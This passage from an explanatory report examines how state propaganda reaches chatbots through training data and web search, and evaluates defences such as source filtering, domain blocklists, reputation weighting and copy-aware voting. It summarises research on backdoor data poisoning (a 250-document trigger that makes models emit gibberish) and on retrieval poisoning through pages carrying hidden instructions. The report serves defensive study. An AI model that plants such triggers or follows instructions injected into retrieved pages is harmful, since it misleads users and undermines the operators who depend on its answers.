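It is unclear how far these results apply to propaganda. The models were tiny by current standards. They also had almost no prior preference between Citroën and Renault, so a little text could sway them. A claim that Ukraine shelled its own monastery would have to compete with many accurate reports, which should make it harder to plant. But a real campaign could vary its wording far more than the researchers did with 40 short texts for each pair.

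### Why a trigger is not a belief

People often cite the finding that 250 documents are enough to "poison" a model of any size. It comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random text followed a trigger phrase. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that in this case meant producing gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behaving normally otherwise.

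The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest to dilute them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to plant a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models much harder to attack.

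This is an important result for security, but it doesn't mean that 250 Pravda articles can make a model believe a story. A trigger differs from a belief about the world in several ways:

- The trigger phrase hardly ever appears in normal text, so adding clean documents doesn't contradict what the model learned about it. Accurate reports do contradict a false story about Ukraine.
- A backdoor affects only people who type the trigger. A propagandist wants to reach everyone who asks about the subject, in whatever words they choose.
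- A backdoor can be very specific. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, similar-looking phrases didn't set it off. A belief has to carry over to new wordings to be of any use.

Backdoors also weaken with further training on clean text, although Souly and colleagues found that this happens slowly and unevenly.

An invented event in a data void may fall somewhere in between. If only a propaganda network has written about a supposed scandal, the training text contains little to contradict it, much as with a trigger, so a few hundred articles might have a large effect. Neither study tested this, and doing so would be more useful for source filtering than another experiment with gibberish.

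### State media and the language of the question

The strongest evidence that propaganda in training data already affects chatbots concerns China. Waight, Yang and colleagues examined this effect in several ways in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026).

They first looked for state-written text in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. For comparison they had 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They compared documents by their five-word sequences, using cosine similarity. If each sequence counts once, this is:

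similarity = number of shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

An overlap of 0.2 or above counted as a match. Two documents with 400 sequences each would need to share at least 80, which is hard to do by accident.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of CulturaX's Chinese portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the name. CulturaX's makers had already cleaned and deduplicated the text, so their standard filters had not removed these documents.

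Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. The rest were on other sites that had presumably copied or quoted the official text. Excluding all of the known domains would therefore have left 88 percent of the matching documents in place. Tonneau and colleagues found the same weakness, on a much smaller scale, when they applied exclusion lists to search results.

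Commercial models also seem to have learned from such text. When the researchers gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases, the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them nearly word for word. They did so no more often for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

#### Testing the effect of state media

To test whether this kind of text changes answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or general web text. They then tuned every copy on the same English instructions and asked it political questions in Chinese. GPT-4o judged which answers were more favourable to China's government.

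After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web pages said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democracy.

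Here the effect survived instruction tuning, unlike in the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained. This is probably because the scripted articles made up all of the additional training text and came last in training, when new text tends to have the most influence. Waight and colleagues say that the experiment shows a plausible mechanism, but that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

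They therefore looked for signs of the same effect in commercial chatbots. If a model relies on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, its answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated to hide the language of the question. They picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. Questions from real users gave similar results when a language model judged the answers.

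The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers asked four models about politics in 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Compared with answers in English, answers in a country's own language favoured its government more where the press was less free. The trend held only for questions about the country itself, so it can't be explained just by models being more polite in some languages. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for a much newer model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries.

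This last comparison is only a correlation. People who live under a government may write about it more warmly than foreigners do, even when the state hasn't scripted what they write. Taken together, though, the studies make a fairly convincing case for state influence.

It is much weaker evidence about the Pravda network. China's government controls most of what appears in the Chinese press and removes criticism, so there is little other text in Chinese to outweigh its own. The Pravda sites add articles to languages such as English and French that already have a lot of independent news. They are probably better able to influence models in smaller languages, where there is less text to outweigh them. Russia isn't among the 37 countries, presumably because too many Russian speakers live elsewhere.

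The language effect also means that a filter that looks adequate in English may leave far more state-written text in other languages.

### Filters that developers could add

The method that Waight and colleagues used to find state-written text could also serve as a filter. A developer would compare each crawled page with a collection of known propaganda and flag pages that share long passages with it. For the Pravda network, the 15 million articles that CheckFirst collected would be an obvious choice. The filter would catch copies on sites missing from an exclusion list. It would also flag news reports and fact-checks that quote the propaganda, so a match should probably lead to a closer look rather than automatic deletion.

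A language model could take that closer look, but it should probably not see where the text comes from. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 short statements, and changed only the supposed author. All four agreed less when the author was "a person from China". For statements on international politics, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by about 24 percent compared with unattributed text. A filter with this bias would delete some pages because of who wrote them, but this check should judge the text and leave filtering by source to a domain list.

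Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately from the main article. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare successive crawls of a page to see what visitors have added. The researchers haven't tested any of these methods. Removing comments looks like the simplest, though the corpus would also lose a lot of ordinary conversation.

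Developers can add better text as well as remove bad text. According to NPR, Zurich researcher Morgan Wack and others found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false stories. Developers therefore have to make sure their filters don't remove fact-checks. A topic filter like Tilde's would delete a Russian-language article debunking a false war story along with the story itself.

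## Excluding and down-ranking sources during search

Training uses a fixed set of pages, but a chatbot that searches the web chooses its sources again for every question. Its operator can filter sources at several points in that process, with different effects at each.

### From a question to a cited page

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build products on the company's Claude models, describes most of this path. Suppose somebody asks whether Russia has captured a certain village:

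1. The model decides whether to search and writes a query. If it answers from memory, no search filter applies. A question about a single fact usually takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more.
2. A search engine looks the query up in its index, a stored catalogue of pages, and ranks the matches. An exclusion list can enter here as part of the query. Google Cloud's instructions for using Claude mention the operator "NOT site:", which makes an engine leave out a domain. A reputation weight also fits here, because the engine is already sorting pages by score.
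3. The model receives the results. Before it does, the system can strike out every domain on an exclusion list, or every domain that isn't on an allowed list. Newer versions of Claude can also write a short program that discards irrelevant results, but this selects for relevance, not reliability.
4. The model may fetch a whole page. The system should check the address again at this point, because the model may have found it in a link or in the user's message.
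5. The model writes its answer and attaches citations. A filter that acted only now would hide the link and leave the claim in the answer.

An allowed list is much stricter than an exclusion list because it blocks every site not on it, including new propaganda sites. It could suit a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from a few dozen sites, but not a general-purpose chatbot.

### Domain controls for developers

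Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft all let developers restrict a search to certain domains or block some. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, blocking a domain also blocks its subdomains. This helps against the Pravda network because most of its sites are now on subdomains. But developers can't use wildcards in domain names to block every address that contains "pravda", so each new domain needs its own entry. A very long list can also make the search fail with an error, which rules out a list anywhere near as long as the 4.6 million addresses that some developers exclude before training.

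An entry can include a path, such as example.com/blog, to block one part of a site. This works for search results but not for fetching pages, because the fetch tool compares only domains. A model that got the address of a blocked blog post elsewhere could still open it.

OpenAI supports filters in its current search tool but not in an older version that it keeps for existing products. The current filter may also let some blocked domains through. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests, or 6 percent. This is a single report, and a page in the source list doesn't necessarily influence the answer, but a developer who relies on such a filter would be wise to check the returned sources.

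### The companies' own lists

People who use a chatbot directly depend on whatever its operator blocks. In September 2026, Adrian Saxton ran small, informal tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Saxton (2026) reports in *The limits of Claude's web access* that the program checks each site's name against a blocklist at Anthropic before it fetches a page. It refused to open Reddit, the BBC, *The Economist* and The Verge, and its search tool also rejected *The Guardian*.

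OpenAI has a similar check, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing*. If OpenAI has flagged a site, ChatGPT's live search won't open it, even if a company's administrator has explicitly allowed it. OpenAI says it blocks sites for security, safety and legal compliance, but site owners have no public way to find out why their site was blocked or to appeal.

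Neither company publishes its full criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether the lists cover propaganda sites. The BBC and *The Guardian* are probably missing because many publishers object to AI companies using their work, and clearly not because they are unreliable. CNN's server, for example, refused a request from Claude but returned a normal page for an ordinary request. Propaganda publishers don't object, and the 37 American sites that NPR investigated explicitly invited AI crawlers. If only the good publishers stay out, a chatbot can face a data void on a subject that newspapers have covered well.

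Nilsson-Julien reports that, in response to the Demos audit, OpenAI and a source familiar with Anthropic pointed to teams that disrupt covert influence operations. Mistral mentioned "context scanning" in its finished assistant. None of them described a rule for excluding unreliable sites from search.

*Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic's updated usage policy covers planting misleading content in the sources that search engines and AI answers draw on. The policy applies to what customers do with Claude, not to which pages Claude reads. AI developers who want a ready-made list can buy NewsGuard's live feed of known Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation sites, according to CEPA, an American think tank.

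### Mixing relevance with reputation

Down-ranking is gentler than exclusion. A simple way to do it is to give each page a weighted average of two scores between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × reputation

The number λ sets how much reputation counts, from 0, where the engine ignores reputation, to 1, where it ignores relevance. The table applies the formula to three invented pages that a search about the captured village might return. The local site has no rating, so the table uses an assumed neutral value of 0.5.

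| Page | Relevance | Reputation | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda site, saying the village has fallen | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Unrated local site, on fighting nearby | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| National newspaper, on the war in general | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Without a reputation weight, the propaganda site ranks first. At a weight of 0.3 it ranks last, though the three scores are close. At 0.6 the newspaper ranks first by a wide margin, but its article may not mention the village. A high weight can therefore fill the results with pages from reputable sources that don't answer the question.

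The reputation assigned to unrated sites also matters. If the local site got a reputation of 0 instead of 0.5, its score would drop to 0.56 at λ = 0.3 and 0.32 at λ = 0.6. In both cases it would rank below a site that the raters know to be bad.

Down-ranking a page helps only if it pushes the page out of the results the model reads. If a search returns only three pages, a chatbot that reads the top ten results will read all three, whatever their order. In a data void, where an engine may find only a handful of relevant pages, down-ranking therefore does very little unless the operator also sets a minimum score for inclusion.

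### A minimum score in practice

The system that Alwasiak and colleagues built to report on whether to trust a news article has such a minimum. They entered it in the 2025 DRAGUN track of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. It works as follows:

1. A small OpenAI language model writes 10 to 20 questions about the article, such as who funds the publisher.
2. The system turns each question into a search query and retrieves up to 1,000 passages from a fixed collection of web pages.
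3. A program called monoT5 re-ranks the passages by relevance, and the system keeps the top 100.
4. A language model judges which of these help answer the question, and the system looks up each site's combined reputation score. Unrated sites get 0.
5. The system selects the three highest-ranked relevant documents that score at least 0.7, and a language model uses the selected evidence to write a short report with citations.

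The paper does not make clear what happens when fewer than three documents qualify. The system may use only the qualifying documents, or it may fall back on relevant documents from low-scoring sites. That fallback would stop the filter from working in data voids, where it matters most.

Alwasiak and colleagues tried four ways of writing the queries, and re-ranking in step 3 raised the average reputation of the retrieved sites with all of them, even though monoT5 ranks by relevance alone. Perhaps well-rated sites tend to answer such questions more fully. A better relevance model may therefore improve the sources somewhat without any list, at least on subjects that good sites cover.

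The effect of the 0.7 minimum is unknown, because the researchers didn't compare reports written with and without it. Human assessors had written down what a good report on each article should contain, and across 30 articles the finished reports averaged about 0.08, presumably out of 1, for matching this. Nine reports scored zero, but the reports rarely contradicted the assessors. Alwasiak and colleagues attribute the low scores to evidence that only partly addressed the articles' claims. Discarding every unrated site could have worsened this problem, but so could weak questions in step 1.

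### The Global Disinformation Index test

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit, tested an exclusion list on a commercial model and published the results on October 12, 2026. It first measured how two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, behaved without an exclusion list. The researchers wrote questions based on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims.

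| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Presented it as true, as a share of all 128 answers | about 20% | about 34% |

The last row, calculated from the others, is a fairer measure of harm than the 70 percent. For example, GDI says Russia never took the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. When asked whether it had, Claude quoted the Russian defence ministry's claim but added that every report it found came from Russian state media and that it couldn't find independent confirmation. Under GDI's categories, this counts as repeating the claim, though it is close to the best answer available.

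Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian capture to stating it as fact. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions, so one or two unusual questions could noticeably change the percentages.

GDI then gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites and compared 34 matched answers with and without it. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list, but for only one with it.

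The list made no clear difference to what Claude told the user. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, presumably the one with the list. GDI rightly says that these numbers are too small to show a difference. If the answers are treated as independent, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the list's effect runs from 14 percentage points less agreement to 31 points more, so a moderate benefit is still possible. GDI would have needed roughly 120 answers in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a fall by half, from 29 to 15 percent.

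### Why the claim can stay when the site goes

The simplest explanation is that other sites carry the same claim. NewsGuard describes propagandists spreading falsehoods through little-read websites, social media posts and sites full of AI-generated articles, and a list of 191 domains won't cover them all. GDI's results for Mistral fit this explanation. The researchers saw Claude read TASS, RT or Sputnik but never saw Mistral do so, yet Mistral repeated the claims just as often as Claude and presented them as true more often.

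The question itself also contains the claim, so a model asked whether Russia took Volnoye may agree if it finds nothing that contradicts this. If the search returns no results, the model should say that no reliable outlet has reported the event. An exclusion list doesn't make it do this, so an operator would have to add that instruction separately.

A list could make some answers worse. Claude could warn about the Volnoye claim because all the reports were identifiably from Russian state media. If a list had removed Sputnik and TASS but left a blog that repeated the story without naming its source, Claude would have had the claim without the best reason to doubt it. GDI didn't test this, and the rise from 10 to 13 is far too small to support it. But the possibility is a good reason for giving the system the source of each claim, even if the operator doesn't want the chatbot to cite those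 pages as evidence.

A claim can still reach a chatbot's answers through another site after the chatbot stops quoting the original source. In one example reported by The Decoder, NewsGuard observed that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, then began to cite the Pravda network's posts on the Russian social network VK. It is unclear whether Microsoft had blocked the sites or the search ranking had changed.

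The change also can't have been complete, because Copilot still often cited Pravda sites when Alyukov and colleagues tested it the following month. The two groups asked different questions, and a partial list might have blocked only some of the network's many addresses.

Blocking VK altogether would remove the network's posts, along with everyone else's. An operator could instead block the network's accounts by their URL paths, if its search tool allows this, but it would have to do the same on every other platform where the network posts.

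Social media posts misled other chatbots too. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six repeated the invented story as fact, and Perplexity cited social media posts as evidence for it.

### Which sites to list

A list aimed only at covert networks may miss most of the state material that chatbots cite. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers from four AI search products during the 2026 Latvian election. Of the Russian-language answers, 34.6 percent cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian.

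Only 44 of the 4,531 citations of such sources led to the Pravda network, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The products much more often cited Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and Ruwiki, the Russian copy of Wikipedia. Excluding every Pravda domain would have left 99 percent of these citations in place.

Data voids don't explain this pattern well, because the sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The share of answers citing them also didn't rise before the election, as one might expect if somebody had been trying to influence it through chatbots. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore put the differences down mainly to how each product selects its sources. The gaps between products support this:

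| Product | Russian-language answers citing a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 57.5% |
| Claude | 41.4% |
| Google AI Overviews | 20.0% |
| OpenAI Search | 16.8% |

Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, but Gemini cites these sources almost three times as often. Google could probably reduce Gemini's rate substantially by changing how it chooses pages in Russian, without waiting for anyone to identify another secret network.

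It is less clear whether a chatbot should exclude all of these sources. The answers were generally factual, and a foreign ministry's website is the natural place to look up what its minister said. But of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media, only 42 named the outlet in the text. A chatbot could at least tell the reader that a report comes from Sputnik, which the Russian state owns.

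## Weighing passages by credibility and independence

No exclusion list removes every page that repeats a false claim, so a chatbot often has to answer from pages that disagree. Its operator can let the model choose which pages to rely on, or use a program to determine how much weight to give each one.

### What models do without help

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't have learned either version in training.

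The researchers first asked each model to pick a version with no sources given. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media account, and asked again. For each pair they calculated:

preference = P(version A, with sources) − P(version A, without sources)

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The researchers averaged the result over 7,440 pairs. They showed each pair in both orders, since models tend to favour an answer because of its position.

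All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

That is a reasonable default, but a propagandist can exploit it by choosing a respectable name. The invented newspapers had names like "The Herald" with a place name added, much like the fake local outlets that NPR found. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related weakness, which is that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a text even when nothing confirms that the text came from that source.

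Repetition easily overrode these preferences. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a version from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| Social media version | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 points |

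When the social media table appeared twice, every model switched to its version, even when both copies came from the same account. When a single table named two accounts, the models kept the government's version. They responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources, which benefits a publisher that copies one article to forty sites.

The effect persists when the copies are reworded. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), the model DeepSeek-R1-8B abandoned its initial answer in 67.6 percent of cases when it read distinct documents contradicting that answer, and in 76.5 percent when it read paraphrases of a single contradicting document. With only one or two documents, though, distinct evidence was more persuasive.

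An instruction to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they further trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when government and social media sources conflicted.

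The experiment probably makes current chatbots look worse than they are, because the models were fairly small and had to answer without reasoning first. It may also overstate how much sources influence models. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes earlier research in which models chose between conflicting pages mainly by relevance to the question, and the publisher had little effect. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the two tables in each pair were equally relevant, so differences in relevance could not outweigh the source's influence.

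### Estimating credibility from agreement

A program can score the pages for credibility before the model reads them. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this without human ratings. It assumes that credible pages resemble one another, so it gives the highest scores to pages that are close in meaning to most of the others.

It converts each page into an embedding and measures the squared distance d between every pair. It then imagines a perfectly true page and estimates how far each real page is from it. If the pages' errors are unrelated, the distance between two pages is the sum of their errors:

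d(A, B) = error(A) + error(B)

Three pages give three such equations, and solving them gives:

error(A) = ½ × [d(A, B) + d(A, C) − d(B, C)]

credibility(A) = 1 / error(A)

Suppose pages A and B are 0.1 apart and page C is 1 away from both. A and B each have an error of ½ × (0.1 + 1 − 1) = 0.05, and C has an error of ½ × (1 + 1 − 0.1) = 0.95. A and B therefore each get a credibility of 20, and C gets about 1.

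A and B should score highly if they are two reporters who independently established the same facts. But two copies of a Pravda article also score highly, and the more exact the copy, the higher the score.

CrEst can pass its scores to the model in two ways. The first labels each page in the prompt as having low, medium or high credibility. It repeats the process with scores from several embedding programs and keeps the answer most similar to the rest. The second changes the model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly each word in the input affects the next word of the answer. It multiplies the attention on each page's words by the page's score, then rescales so that the total stays the same. This requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a model from another company can't normally use the second method.

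Labels raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 43 to 50 percent on questions that require combining several pages, and changing the model's attention raised accuracy to 48 percent. Labels had less consistent effects on Gemma 7B, raising its accuracy from 49 to 70 percent on one set of questions but lowering it from 27 to 23 percent on another.

Adila and colleagues also replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in 20 to 80 percent of the pages that contained it. CrEst's labels still beat a rival method in which the model reasons about each page. But changing the answer in an otherwise accurate page is very different from filling the results with copies of an invented story. The researchers acknowledge that CrEst can fail when more than half of the pages are unreliable, but they consider this rare. That may be true of searches in general, but not of data voids.

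### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads all the retrieved pages at once, one malicious page can affect how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each page, or small group of pages, separately. A program then combines the answers.

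For multiple-choice questions, each page's answer can count as a vote. The method guarantees the result if the winner's lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of malicious pages. Suppose two of ten pages are malicious, and the eight honest pages split six to two for the right answer. Their lead of four is larger than two, so nothing written on the malicious pages can change the outcome. If five of the ten pages are malicious, the lead is at most five even when all the honest pages agree, so the method can't guarantee the result.

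Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the pages as input. Another version runs the model on each page separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word.

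Xiang and colleagues' defence could guarantee a correct answer to about 70 percent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 percent of short-answer ones when one page in ten was malicious, whatever the attacker wrote. In tests with actual attacks, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer at most 15 percent of the time, compared with over 90 percent in the worst cases without the defence.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also use the search engine's ranking. Their method works as follows:

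1. The model answers the question from each page separately.
2. A second program checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The method finds the largest set of pages in which no two answers contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked pages.
4. The model answers again, using only that set.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about recent news. One of the ten pages contained hidden instructions to give a wrong answer.

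| Malicious page | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% |
| Ranked first | 49% | 70% |
| Ranked tenth | 64% | 76% |

The defence's most attractive feature is that it barely reduces accuracy when there is no attack. Shen and colleagues proved that it very probably excludes every malicious page if such pages make up at most a fifth of the results. They also proved that it certainly does so if malicious pages make up less than half of the results and the program makes no errors in detecting contradictions.

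The first proof applies when there are many pages and the program makes few errors. If eight out of ten pages are honest, the program must wrongly find contradictions in fewer than about 6 percent of pairs of honest pages. The researchers' program makes errors of all kinds on about 9 percent of ordinary test pairs, so the proof may not cover a normal search, and the test results are better evidence that the method works.

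A newer method, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also relies on a majority, but of groups of pages. It forms every possible group of a fixed size and looks for the meaning that more than half of the groups share. If two of ten pages are malicious, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, which is more than half. If three are malicious, only 21 pairs are clean, and the guarantee fails. In a test with a fifth of the pages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1 percent of the time and the system's accuracy was 71 percent.

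### Giving reliable sources more votes

These methods mostly give each page an equal vote. In Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, a source's vote depends on its record, which the system works out by comparing sources:

1. It takes a set of test questions and has the model answer each one from each source separately.
2. It starts with equal weights and treats the most popular answer to each question as correct.
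3. It calculates each source's reliability r, the share of its answers that match the popular ones. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.
4. It sets each source's weight to N × r − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats from step 2 with the new weights until they settle.

With N possible answers, a source that guesses at random is right 1/N of the time, so its weight is zero.

In one example, two sources said that a television series would return in November 2018, and one said November 2017. A majority vote would have picked 2018. The system had estimated the first two sources' reliability at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third's at 0.89, so it correctly picked 2017.

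Hwang and colleagues also applied the method to real claims, comparing them against Google News. It estimated one politician's reliability at 17.5 percent, while fact-checkers had found 16.5 percent of the claims true. Its verdicts on two politicians' claims were 93 to 95 percent accurate. For an X account that posts breaking news, accuracy fell to 80 percent because fewer outlets had covered the same events.

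Ready-made reputation scores avoid this problem for established sites. When Yao and colleagues had models answer medical and current affairs questions from the five most authoritative pages instead of all ten, accuracy rose by 13 to 16 percentage points. But a new network has no reputation, and a system that learns reliability from agreement can rate false sources above honest ones. If four of five sources always gave the same false answer, step 2 would treat that answer as correct. Each of the four would get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 4, and the honest source a weight of −1.

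### Five pages, four from one network

Suppose a search about the Ukrainian village from the previous section returns five pages. Four belong to one propaganda network and say the village has fallen. The fifth, from a national newspaper with a reputation score of 0.9, correctly reports that Ukraine still holds it. The network's sites are new, so the system gives each the neutral score of 0.5.

| Method | Fallen | Still held | Outcome |
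|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 4 | 1 | Wrong |
| Reputation-weighted vote | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 0.9 | Wrong |
| Same, with the sites rated 0.1 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 | Right |
| Network counted once, no reputation | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Network counted once, with reputation | 0.5 | 0.9 | Right |
| Same, but one network site missed | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.9 | Wrong |

Reputation alone works only if somebody has already given the sites low scores. With four sites, the network wins if each scores above 0.225. ReliabilityRAG would also choose the network, because its four pages agree with one another and form the largest consistent set. The newspaper's higher rank would matter only in a tie.

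Counting the network once fixes this, but if the system fails to connect one of the four sites to the rest, the network gets two votes and wins again, as the last row shows. A copy on an ordinary blog that hides its origin would have the same effect.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

All these voting methods assume that most sources are honest and that their errors are independent. Independence makes agreement useful. If four sources are each wrong 20 percent of the time, independently, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.2⁴, or one in 625. If three of them copy the fourth, the chance is one in five. A coordinated network breaks both assumptions, since one operator can supply enough agreeing pages to form a majority.

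*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) compares two ways of combining 16 reports into an estimate with a range of uncertainty. ("Sybil" is a computer security term for one actor posing as many.) One method treats every report as independent, while the other accounts for which reports share an origin. When all 16 reports came from one piece of evidence, the true value fell inside the first method's range only 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the second. When every report had its own evidence, the figure was 93 percent for both.

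A system can look for copying in the answers themselves. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, use the fact that there is usually one right answer but many wrong ones, so two sources that share a mistake have probably copied. Suppose two sources are each right 80 percent of the time, there are ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80 percent of its entries:

| | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies the other |
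|---|---|---|
| Both give the right answer | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.77 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.004 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.16 |

A shared right answer is only 1.2 times as likely under copying, but a shared wrong answer is 40 times as likely. The researchers' program combines such comparisons over many facts to estimate p, the probability that one source copies from the other. It then goes through the sources in order and reduces each vote for every earlier source that it may have copied:

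vote = (1 − c × p₁) × (1 − c × p₂) × …

Here c is the share of entries that a copier copies. If c is 0.8 and p is 0.95 for each pair of the four network sites, their votes are 1, 0.24, 0.06 and 0.01, for a total of 1.31 instead of 4. Multiplying by a reputation of 0.5 lowers the network's total to 0.66, which is less than the newspaper's. The system can therefore discount suspected copies without being certain that they are copies.

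Dong and colleagues tested this on the authors that 877 online bookshops listed for their books. A simple majority vote gave the correct authors for 71 of 100 sampled books. Accounting for copying between shops raised this to 83, and also considering the shops' accuracy and the similarity of their lists raised it to 89.

Copying is harder to detect in propaganda networks, because they have a reason to hide it and the system has to know which answers are mistakes. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that detecting copying from shared errors stops working when sites copy from a good source, since they then share few errors. Sites in a network that mostly republishes accurate news would look independent until they published a lie. Evidence such as shared servers or copied text is likely to be more useful for grouping them.

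Having a program do the grouping before the model reads the pages, as *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes, seems better than asking the model to ignore copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that in earlier research, telling a model about the documents' sources could slightly weaken the effect of documents that weren't copies. Deleting duplicates without regard to their source, which Schuster and colleagues warn against, is also risky because the surviving copy may come from the disinformation network.

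### When only the network has the story

If the newspaper's page were missing from the example, counting the network as one source would still leave one vote for "fallen" and none against, since no way of counting votes can add a second independent source.

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and Hwang and colleagues' system all make this worse by ignoring pages from which the model answers "I don't know". This is sensible in an ordinary search, but if only three of ten pages mention the claim and all three belong to the network, the network has all the votes that are counted. RobustRAG's keyword threshold also falls when few pages give an answer, so a keyword from a single page could pass.

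An operator could require at least two independent groups of sources before the chatbot states a disputed claim as fact. If it finds only one group, the chatbot can say who makes the claim and that it found no independent confirmation, or it can decline to answer.

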